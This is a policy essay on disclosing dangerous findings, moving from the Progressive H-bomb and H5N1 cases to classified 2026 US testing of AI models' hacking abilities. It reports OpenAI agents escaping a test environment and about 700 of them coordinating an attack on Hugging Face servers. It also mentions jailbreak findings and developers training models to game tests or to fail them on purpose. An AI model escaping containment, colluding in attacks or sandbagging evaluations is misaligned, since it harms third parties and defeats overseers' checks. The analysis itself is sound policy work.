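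The magazine relied on the Supreme Court's 1971 ruling on the Pentagon Papers. Warren replied that the Papers were historical, while Morland's article described a current weapon and came under a specific statute, the Atomic Energy Act. He also considered a mistaken ban on the article less serious than a nuclear war, because a court could later reverse the ban. As far as he knew, his injunction was the first of its kind issued by an American court.

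Warren could find "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. That is persuasive for most debates about nuclear weapons, such as whether to build more of them, but less so for Morland's argument that an amateur could find the secret. Readers could not check that claim without seeing what he had found.

The government's position weakened over the next six months. Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at Livermore, disputed its claims about how much was still secret. He also wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe, the government's most prominent witness, and sent him documents about a Soviet scientist's disclosures in 1976. The government kept the letter classified until 2001, and Morland (2002) later published it. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union also found detailed information about hydrogen bombs in a report on the library shelves at Los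 Alamos, another weapons laboratory. Officials said they had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren refused to lift the ban on that basis.

Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois wrote to Senator John Glenn that the government, in its case to suppress Morland's article, had confirmed that his design was essentially correct. Nobody could have established this from unclassified sources, they said. The Energy Department classified the letter, but a student newspaper in California printed it anyway.

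Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected nuclear information as a hobby, then described his own version of the design in a letter to another senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* in Wisconsin published the letter on September 16. The next day the Justice Department announced that it would drop its case because publication had made it moot. The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 in a one-word disposition, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in its November issue.

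The government dropped the case, so the appeals court never decided whether officials may ban an article that a writer assembled without access to secret documents. There is no public evidence that Morland's article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb, although a government with such evidence might well keep it secret.

### The bird flu papers

The Federation of American Scientists had warned Warren that similar disputes would arise over other technologies. It gave the example of recombinant DNA, which might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish but that the public badly needed to discuss. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that he had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin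 had obtained similar results.

By January 2012, H5N1 had killed 340 of the 577 people with laboratory-confirmed infections. Scientists disagreed about the true death rate because mild cases often went uncounted. The virus was not known to spread steadily from person to person, but the experiments suggested that it might become able to do so.

The American government had funded both teams. Fouchier had submitted his team's paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had submitted his team's to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the government, reviewed both papers. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish them without the details needed to repeat the experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board had no power to order this. Under the plan, the public would get the conclusions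 and certain authorised researchers would get everything, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes.

Nobody found a workable way to share the details only with the people who needed them. Many of those who most needed them worked in countries where H5N1 was infecting poultry, and they wanted to know which mutations to look for so they could spot a pandemic early. The same list could also help someone start a pandemic, so someone would have had to decide which laboratories around the world could be trusted with it and keep them from passing it on. Classifying the papers would have shut out most of the foreign scientists who needed them, and Fouchier had done his work in the Netherlands anyway.

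Twenty-two scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication after a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012. The American government then asked the board to look at the revised papers. Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. In March the board reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

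The board's members had concluded that the research was less dangerous than it first seemed, though the six votes against publishing Fouchier's paper suggest that the new information had not reassured everyone. The board also had a practical reason for its decision. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes Ken Berns, a member, as saying that "they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international mechanism for sharing the details and no agency would take on the job. Without a way to share the methods selectively, the board had to choose between giving them to everybody and giving them to almost nobody.

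It was also a bad time to start designing such a system. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results over such risks after scientists had submitted them to a journal. By then Fouchier had announced his main result, and several people had read the papers. Flu researchers paused such experiments for a year from January 2012, but Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, found that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research.

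### Flaws in software

A dangerous method is easier to share selectively when only one organisation needs it. If a government agency discovers a flaw in a program, the company that makes the program can usually fix it, but only if it knows exactly what is wrong. The agency may prefer to say nothing and use the flaw to spy on foreign governments or criminals. But someone else may find the same flaw or steal the agency's tools. In May 2017 the WannaCry computer attack disrupted British hospitals and many other victims, using a technique that hackers had stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA).

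American officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to weigh these interests. The White House published its charter in November 2017, partly in response to allegations that attackers had exploited flaws the government had kept secret, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* (2017). The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government [Charter]* favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

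An agency that finds a new flaw reports it to the NSA, which acts as the process's secretariat and alerts the other agencies. Gizmodo reported that they have five days to consider it, or less if an attack is under way. Disagreements go to the Equities Review Board, whose members come from ten departments and agencies. Some, such as the CIA and the Defense Department, have obvious uses for secret flaws, while others, such as the Treasury and the Commerce Department, have more reason to want them fixed. The board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't. An agency that objects to the result can appeal to the National Security Council, and the dispute can go from there to the president. Software companies, courts and legislators have no part in the decision.

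If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the government tells the company within seven business days when possible, according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017). If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it must reconsider every year. It can also choose something in between, such as telling certain organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, informing allied governments in secret, or alerting the company indirectly. The bird flu board had no comparable options that were workable.

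The charter's main gap is an exemption for flaws covered by agreements with contractors or foreign partners. An agency that agrees to keep a hacking tool's details secret when buying it may never have to submit the underlying flaw for review. The process also rests on executive policy. In FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), Andi Wilson, a policy analyst at the think tank New America, warned that any administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen". A group of senators had introduced a bill in May 2017 to write the process into law.

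The charter required an annual report with at least an unclassified summary, but said only that the government "may" give it to Congress. Congress made reporting compulsory in December 2019. The intelligence committees now receive classified figures each year on how many flaws agencies submitted and how many they disclosed, with an unclassified appendix that gives the number disclosed and the number known to be fixed. The first of these figures became public in early 2025, when the government revealed that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. It did not reveal how many it had kept secret, so outsiders could not tell whether it had disclosed most of the flaws or a small fraction.

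### When a conclusion is safe to publish

When readers need a conclusion to decide on a policy, it is usually safe to publish it without the method. Voters and legislators did not need to know the shape of an explosive charge to discuss whether more countries might soon get the bomb. But they needed some reason to believe the finding, and without the method they had to trust the officials who announced it. The Joint Committee partly solved this problem for the Nth Country Experiment, because its members could read the secret report and question the physicists.

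Even a bare conclusion can help a rival. The Nth Country physicists counted "knowing that a bomb could be built" among their advantages over the scientists at wartime Los Alamos. Smyth revealed nothing new by confirming this, since Hiroshima had already proved it. But announcing that an untried weapon works could save a rival years of doubt, and naming the approach that worked could save more. Officials therefore have to ask what others already know, as Smyth and Tolman did, before they treat a finding without instructions as harmless.

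A finding's conclusion is hardest to separate from its method when the people who must act on the finding need the method. A software company can't repair a flaw if it is told only that one exists, and a public warning might prompt attackers to look for it. Officials can tell the company first, but the repair may later show attackers where the flaw was in computers that nobody has updated. No single recipient of a health warning about bird flu could have fixed the problem for everyone else. Officials who expect a finding of that kind would need to agree before the results arrive on who will receive the details and who will run the system.

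## Classified findings about AI capabilities in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump issued an order that classified the government's tests of AI models' ability to break into computers and let officials decide which developers and researchers would learn the results. Most of the public argument since then has been about documents that the order did not classify.

### Executive Order 14409

The White House issued *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409) on June 2, 2026. In section 3, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies also had to set a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes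 that decision after consulting the national cyber director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House, and several other officials. The tests concern only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

The agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order gives a company no right to see its own model's results or to appeal a designation. It does not specify whether designations are classified, so officials might be able to announce that a model had crossed the threshold while keeping the tests secret.

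Section 3 also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building would be covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" who get the model before the public, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order places the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as the period before public release. The section does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

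The order does not require anyone to report any of this to Congress. Because the NSA is an intelligence agency, the general duty to keep the intelligence committees informed may cover part of it, but that duty may not extend to testing a company's product. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explained the order to legislators and noted that the order does not define a covered frontier model. The service also warned that the reviews could miss dangers if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days were too short.

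The government has decent reasons to keep a hacking test secret. Developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published one, and a foreign government could learn which attacks American officials worry about. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, criticised the secrecy around the framework but acknowledged that "there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark", as Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026). But secrecy also means that nobody outside the government can check whether the tests measure anything useful or whether officials apply the threshold equally to every company.

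### The directive to Anthropic

Officials soon acted on a finding they did not publish. On June 12 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to stop foreign nationals from using its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit later filed in its lawsuit over the framework. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

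The department issued its directive under its power over exports, not under the new order. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five senators described the reason as an undisclosed national security concern that officials later called a narrow "jailbreak" finding. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic said the concern did not justify the directive. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift it, arguing that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted all the controls four days later.

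Customers around the world lost access for up to 18 days and could not judge whether the finding was serious. The experts' argument was relevant only if the government was worried about what the models could do in general, not if the worry was that someone had found an unusually easy way past the safeguards.

### The halt at CAISI

Until June, the main public source of American government findings on AI models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing unit in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration had set it up as the AI Safety Institute. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2025, under its new name, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak,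 compared with 8% for the American models they tested.

In early May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). White House officials told the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to take its announcement down. About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies implemented the order. CAISI continued to test models internally. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reprints the Journal's story.

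The newspaper's sources disagreed about the motive. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation, and were upset that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) noted that the order gave CAISI no role, although it requires the agencies to consult the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together.

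Because this was not classification, officials did not have to describe any harm from disclosure or set a date for release. CAISI also had no obligation to publish, so it could not cite one in reply. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to their models but, as the Congressional Research Service observed, did not provide for public transparency.

In November the unit still was not publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), so the halt has outlasted its stated reason if implementation ended with the order's last deadline on August 1. By then the unit had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent leader. The White House had forced out one director within days of his hiring in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The unit's budget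 was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Two former officials also told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the office might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the unit more money and attention.

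On November 24 the centre released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI, and "uplift" usually means the extra ability a model gives its user. Guidance on measuring uplift may help other testers, but it does not replace the assessments of particular models that CAISI used to publish.

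### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its voluntary AI framework by the August 1 deadline but declined to release it. Trump's order had classified the benchmarking process but not the framework, and policymakers had expected to see its details. On August 3 an official said that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft.

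The next day officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies. Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller firms attended. Companies that were not invited had to rely on press reports.

Within hours, people briefed on the meetings described some of the contents to reporters, none of which would obviously help a hacker. They told Axios that the framework covered only closed models, which users cannot download, that had state-of-the-art capabilities and posed national security risks. It did not clearly define those capabilities or risks. The government would store models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and keep detailed logs, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials encouraged companies to submit models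 that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

Mitchell reported that the administration's defenders said the document was kept secret for national security and because it was still changing. The second reason is weak, because officials had been willing to show companies an unfinished draft and could have published the text marked as provisional. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the White House had chosen to block the release of a framework that shaped access to the most advanced models.

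Neither the administration nor the companies have to publish what a review finds, or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that the company had submitted its new Astra model for review and called the process "productive", but readers still had no account of what the government had concluded about the model.

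That month, more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor (2026) reported. Groups ranging from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They argued that more public discussion would help the government keep both its lead over China and the public's trust.

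### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent freedom of information requests to the national cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It asked for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of participating companies. It also asked for the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the White House had announced in July to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Anticipating a refusal, it asked in its *Combined FOIA Requests* (Protect Democracy, 2026) for an index of anything the agencies withheld.

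The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy appealed but had received no answer by September 1, when it sued, according to its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). It asked the court to order the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and to release the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30. It argued that companies were releasing new models so often that information about the reviews would be outdated within weeks. The group told the court it was not seeking the secret benchmarks or thresholds.

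The science office soon released 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. They revealed little except that the office's director and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions, as Marcus noted in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records.

On October 30 the cyber director's office replied for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and it withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and the index that came with it:

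| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (protected by another statute), 5 (internal advice) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

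The first message about trusted partners in the index predates the framework by more than a month, so officials were choosing who could use a model before they had finished the rules for choosing. The government identified the draft order as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. In the final order, Trump cited only his authority under "the Constitution and the laws", without naming a statute. The index lists no terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE.

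#### When the framework became classified

Since the government cites Exemption 1, it must now regard at least part of the framework as classified. Bot Mutiny's summary gives no date for the decision to classify it. The official's remark on August 3 suggests that the framework was unclassified when officials finished it. The remark was anonymous and loosely worded, so it is not strong evidence on its own. But the August 4 meeting also suggests this, because officials would be unlikely to share secrets at a briefing for a mixed group of technology firms.

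Officials may have classified the framework later. Under the Obama administration's order, an agency can classify documents even after someone has requested them, but it must classify each one individually, and the agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official must take part in or direct the work. If that happened here, a named person made the decision, and the court can ask when and why.

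Perhaps only a few passages are secret, such as a description of the threshold. If so, the agencies would normally have to release the rest, but they told Protect Democracy that they could not reasonably separate anything from the secret parts. That is hard to believe, because the document seems, from what people at the briefings described, to be largely about storage, access and procedure.

The letter also predicts "grave damage to national security", which falls between the official tests for Secret and Top Secret. This may be careless drafting, but the level should have been easy to state if someone had formally chosen one.

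The government's other grounds for withholding the framework vary in strength. It relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, but it is not obvious how that covers rules the government wrote itself. The exemption for internal advice fits the draft order better than a framework the White House had called complete, although the government also claimed that exemption for communications with the president. Its claim that the lists of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists is more plausible.

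On November 6, Bot Mutiny reported finding no court ruling on any of these grounds in the documents it had reviewed. A judge could read the seven-page framework privately in a few minutes.

### What legislators learned

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, said that in a secret test, an AI model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. No agency had publicly confirmed it when IBTimes UK published *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*.

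Later that month an anonymous official gave a narrower account to the Associated Press. Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested the company's Mythos model on highly secure government systems. The testing was part of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to find flaws in their software. The model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

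| | Warner | Anonymous official |
|---|---|---|
| What the model did | Broke into systems | Identified certain vulnerabilities |
| How many systems | Almost all classified systems | Not given |
| How long it took | Hours | Hours to find the flaws |

The difference matters because finding a flaw is a step short of breaking in. Warner relayed a general's account in one sentence and may have simplified it. The official had reason to reassure people and spoke only about the first hours, which leaves open whether the model broke in later. Both accounts support the conclusion that the model quickly found weaknesses in very sensitive systems, but Warner is the only source for "almost all."

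A detailed report would settle the matter but could reveal the weaknesses to foreign intelligence services. Warner gave the public the most dramatic version of the conclusion and none of the evidence. Neither account shows whether Rudd's remark was classified. If it was, Warner disclosed much more than Ron Wyden had with his hints about phone records.

On August 3 Warner and four other Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, sent the letter describing the Anthropic directive. They asked six senior officials for an unclassified answer within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". Their nine questions covered the standards and legal authority for restricting a model, each agency's role and how a company could appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk,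 the central issue in the Anthropic dispute.

The senators asked how the government makes decisions but did not ask what its tests had found. They asked about the NSA's role but did not write to its director, who decides which models are covered. As individual members of the minority party, they could not compel an answer. On September 1, shortly before the 30 days ran out, Protect Democracy told the court that Congress had still not seen the rules. Legislators also began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing, according to the Associated Press.

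Congress had a practical reason to want the details. GOLD EAGLE depends on companies sharing information about software flaws, and the 2015 Act protects them from liability when they do. Those protections were due to expire on September 30, and a senior administration official had said that without them "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Legislators therefore had to decide whether to extend them, although the administration had not published the program's terms.

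### What companies and the British institute published

Some findings about dangerous AI behaviour reached the public quickly in 2026, mostly from outside the American government. In July OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on how this happened. The same day METR and Redwood Research, two independent evaluation groups, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on a message board and that some 700 had joined the attack.

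Protect Democracy used the case to argue that safety work depends on prompt disclosure. The case is also a good example of how much detail investigators can publish about a cyberattack by AI. But OpenAI had invited the outside evaluators, and a company that wanted to keep an embarrassing test result private could choose not to invite any.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models and publishes some of its results. One of its joint tests with the American unit, published in December 2024, evaluated the abilities of OpenAI's o1 model in cyberattacks, biology, and software and AI development. The testers cautioned that their time and resources were limited, and that more of either could have widened their findings.

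Readers could therefore see the conclusions and some reasons for caution. When OpenAI submitted Astra for the American review in 2026, the public got only Altman's word "productive", which did not indicate how dangerous the reviewers thought the model was.

In 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, the institute said it would publish only selected results and would restrict proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It also said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate its tests. That year it published results for five models, identified only by colour names. Outsiders can't tell from its published reports how many worrying results it has held back.

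The NSA has more to protect than the British institute, because a report on the Mythos test could expose flaws in systems that hold secrets, while an evaluation of a commercial model need not reveal anything about government computers. CAISI is a fairer comparison with the British institute, because it is also a civilian body and the two had published the o1 evaluation together. The White House stopped that work without publicly identifying anything in CAISI's earlier assessments that had caused harm.

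## Applying the disclosure routes to AI findings

A report on a dangerous AI model usually contains several kinds of information, and officials can release some kinds sooner than others. The government's reports from 2026 are not public, so an invented example can help separate these kinds.

### An invented finding about hospitals

In this invented example, a developer lets the National Security Agency (NSA) test an unreleased model under the voluntary framework that followed Executive Order 14409. The testers build a replica of a network that many American hospitals use, in which one piece of server software connects patient records to drug pumps. The model breaks into the replica without human help in 17 of 20 attempts, above the threshold for concern of 10. It gets in through a previously unreported flaw in the server software. The NSA finishes a classified report on day 14, and the developer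 plans to release the model to trusted partners on day 30.

| Part of the report | Who could safely know it, and when | Harm from release | Harm from secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion: the model can break into this type of network | Committees and affected hospitals at once; the public when a fix is out | Attackers learn where to look | Hospitals do not prepare |
| Confidence: moderate, because nobody was defending the replica | Everyone who gets the conclusion | Almost none | Readers treat the result as certain, or dismiss it |
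| Score and threshold: 17 of 20, against 10 | Committees and the developer at once; the public in general terms | Developers aim just below the threshold | Nobody can check that officials treat companies equally |
| Test method | Cleared committee staff and a few outside experts | Developers train for the test, and attackers see what it misses | A bad test goes unnoticed |
| Unpatched flaw | The software's maker at once; hospitals with the fix; the public after most have installed it | Attacks on hospitals | The flaw stays open until someone else finds it |
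| Company information: the model's name, safeguards and release date | Officials and committees at once; the public mostly after release | Rivals gain, and companies stop volunteering models | Customers cannot tell which model the finding concerns |

The conclusion is often the safest part of a report to publish, but a finding that an AI model can break into hospital networks names a target. Attackers who read it on day 15 would know that a flaw exists and could set other models to look for it. The NSA could instead announce that a model under review had broken into a network used in an essential service, and name hospitals once a fix was out. That would tell legislators enough to start asking questions, but hospitals would still need a private warning. An agency head can share classified information with people who lack clearances to respond to an imminent threat to life, although officials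 might doubt that an unreleased model poses one.

The NSA might also want to keep the flaw for spying. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process exists to weigh that interest against the case for fixing the flaw, and that case would be very strong here.

### The example on each route

Committee access would be the fastest route. The NSA could brief the intelligence committees on day 15, and their staff could ask whether anyone had told the software's maker about the flaw. But the agency might argue that testing a company's product is not an "intelligence activity" and that it therefore has no duty to volunteer the result. Members who did learn of the flaw could not warn the hospitals they represent. They could alert the committees that handle health policy, but the members of those committees would also have to keep it secret.

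If a committee tried to negotiate a public version, the two sides would probably argue over the word "hospital". They might agree on "a network used in an essential service" until the fix came out. Reviewers could clear a two-page text in a few days if they wanted to, but the 28 pages on Saudi Arabia were also short and stayed secret for 13 years.

No federal statute appears to require a public report on a finding like this, and Congress is very unlikely to be able to pass such a statute between day 14 and day 30. A law passed in advance could order the NSA to publish the conclusion, the level of confidence in it and any dissents within ten days of the fix. The law would also need to set a deadline for telling the software's maker about the flaw. Otherwise the agency could delay the fix, and therefore publication, by waiting to tell the maker.

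The Senate intelligence committee could vote to publish the conclusion. If a member asked for a vote on day 15, the committee would have to hold it by day 20, and the president would have until day 25 to object. If the president objected, the full Senate might not vote until about day 40. The committee would also need a copy of the report. It should wait for the fix before naming hospitals.

The NSA would not have to answer a records request sent on day 15 until about day 43. The requester would have to guess that the report existed, and the NSA could refuse to confirm or deny that it did. In the real dispute over the framework, Protect Democracy waited 84 days for a reply that withheld every page. The request would be more useful later, once the flaw was no longer dangerous and a judge could separate the conclusion from the test method.

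So legislators would probably be the only people outside the executive branch and the companies involved to learn of the finding before day 30, unless officials chose to publish it.

### Thirty days against the precedents

The earlier cases give some idea of how much disclosure could happen during the access period.

| Case | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the CIA detention report | Committee adopts the full report | Publication | 726 |
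| UK report on Russia | Report reaches the prime minister | Publication | 278 |
| COVID-19 origins report | President signs the law | Publication | 95 |
| Republican memo of 2018 | Committee votes to publish | Publication | 4 |
| Access to a covered AI model | Developer gives access | Release to trusted partners | Up to 30 |

The periods are not strictly comparable, because the 30 days have to cover the testing as well as any argument about disclosure, whereas each of the other periods began with a finished text, a vote or a law. The differences between the precedents are still informative. The two fastest cases had a willing president or a legal deadline, while nobody could make the prime minister hurry over the Russia report.

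A longer access period would help only a little. Ferren and Nguyen report in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* that President Trump nearly signed an earlier version of the order with a 90-day review, but withdrew it over concerns that the wait would hurt American companies competing with China. Officials would have missed even a 90-day deadline with the COVID-19 report.

It is also unclear what happens when the 30 days run out. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that the review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which reached users through a restricted two-week rollout, exposed gaps in the rules. In her view, they leave unclear when the period starts, what justifies an extension and what happens when it expires.

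Disclosure after day 30 can't affect the decision to release the model, but the finding can still be useful. Hospitals will need to know what the model can do for as long as people use it, and legislators can apply the lesson to the next model.

### What is different about AI findings

AI findings go out of date quickly. Nguyen, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, writes that the most advanced capabilities improve over months, not years. A model that seems unremarkable when tested on its own may also later become capable of hacking, when someone connects it to other software and gives it access to real networks. If negotiations over the hospital report took two years, the public text would therefore describe an old model and, hopefully, a flaw that hospitals had long since repaired.

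This is also a reason to shorten the period of secrecy. The ten-year default for declassification makes sense for a spy's reporting, but it makes little sense for a test score that newer models might beat within a year. Officials could keep the test method secret for longer, because they may use it again.

Outsiders may also rediscover a finding. Ferren notes that researchers have used open-weight models, which anyone can download, to reproduce the kind of reasoning Anthropic's Mythos model uses to find flaws. A software flaw is unlikely to stay hidden for decades, as the hydrogen bomb's design largely did, when thousands of people can run similar models. This is a better reason to fix the flaw quickly than to announce it, since attackers search harder when they know there is something to find.

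AI companies own much of the evidence about their models. The CIA held the records of its own prisons, but before an AI model is released, only its developer and anyone the developer lets in can test it. The government therefore depends on companies for much of its evidence. It also has less control over secrecy, because officials generally can't classify a company's own test results. The developer in the hospital example could probably run its own test and publish the result, though it might not want to because the result could frighten customers.

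Finally, a developer may contest a designation. Unlike the unnamed Canadian politicians whom a redacted report accused of helping foreign states, it has lawyers and engineers to help it do so. It might show that the replica network ran outdated software that few hospitals still use, which officials should want to know before they act. But it can't make that argument without seeing the evidence. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, warns that developers' own staff may not learn the results if they lack clearances. A developer also has money at stake, so officials can't just take its word that a finding is wrong.

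### The case for keeping findings secret

Publishing the government's tests could show attackers which attacks officials would miss. If a published test covered 40 kinds of attack, a foreign intelligence service could concentrate on the others. Hickok, a severe critic of the order, accepts that classifying the tests keeps adversaries from working out which attacks officials can detect.

A published finding can also help attackers even after a fix exists. Ferren argues that finding flaws is often the easy part, and that organisations with little money, such as school districts and water plants, struggle to install repairs. A small hospital could have the same problem. The release date of a fix is therefore only a rough guide to when publication becomes safe, and officials would have reason to wait until most hospitals had installed the fix.

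Developers could also train a model to do well on a published test without making it safer. A company that wanted to avoid review could make its model fail at the tasks that trigger a designation.

Even announcing that a model crossed the threshold is risky, because thieves learn which model is worth stealing. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights, the numbers that make a model work. This objection is weaker than the others, since developers usually advertise what their models can do.

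The hardest problem is getting companies to cooperate. The American reviews are voluntary, so a company that expects bad publicity may submit only polished models, or none. Nguyen thinks the framework will work only if both sides treat access as genuine collaboration.

Britain's experience is some evidence that publishing findings need not stop companies from cooperating with government testers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that Britain's AI Security Institute found. Neither company's documentation lists any from CAISI, the American testing centre, although CAISI was still testing models. Like CAISI, the British institute can't compel companies to cooperate. However, the companies wrote those documents themselves, and they may be less willing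 to help a government that publishes its own assessment.

### What the framework's critics propose

De Mooy accepts that the government should review advanced models before release and keep some technical details secret. She would make the rest of the process public, including how many models officials reviewed each year, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Congress would get unclassified summaries. If officials restricted a model, they would have to tell the public promptly and give a reason.

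She would also have officials publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review. Her precedent is export control, where the government has long published limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods secret. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a key's length is easy to check, while a developer has to run difficult tests to learn how well its model hacks. De Mooy sees a similar problem with thresholds based on computing power, because additional training that uses little computing power can make a model more dangerous without pushing it past the threshold.

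A developer would get a written explanation of any decision, with narrow redactions, and could appeal to another government authority. If the review period ended without a decision, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. That would prevent endless delay but put the public at risk if the testers ran out of time. De Mooy also wants consequences for officials who fail to report, such as a duty to notify an inspector general and an expiry date that would send the program back to Congress.

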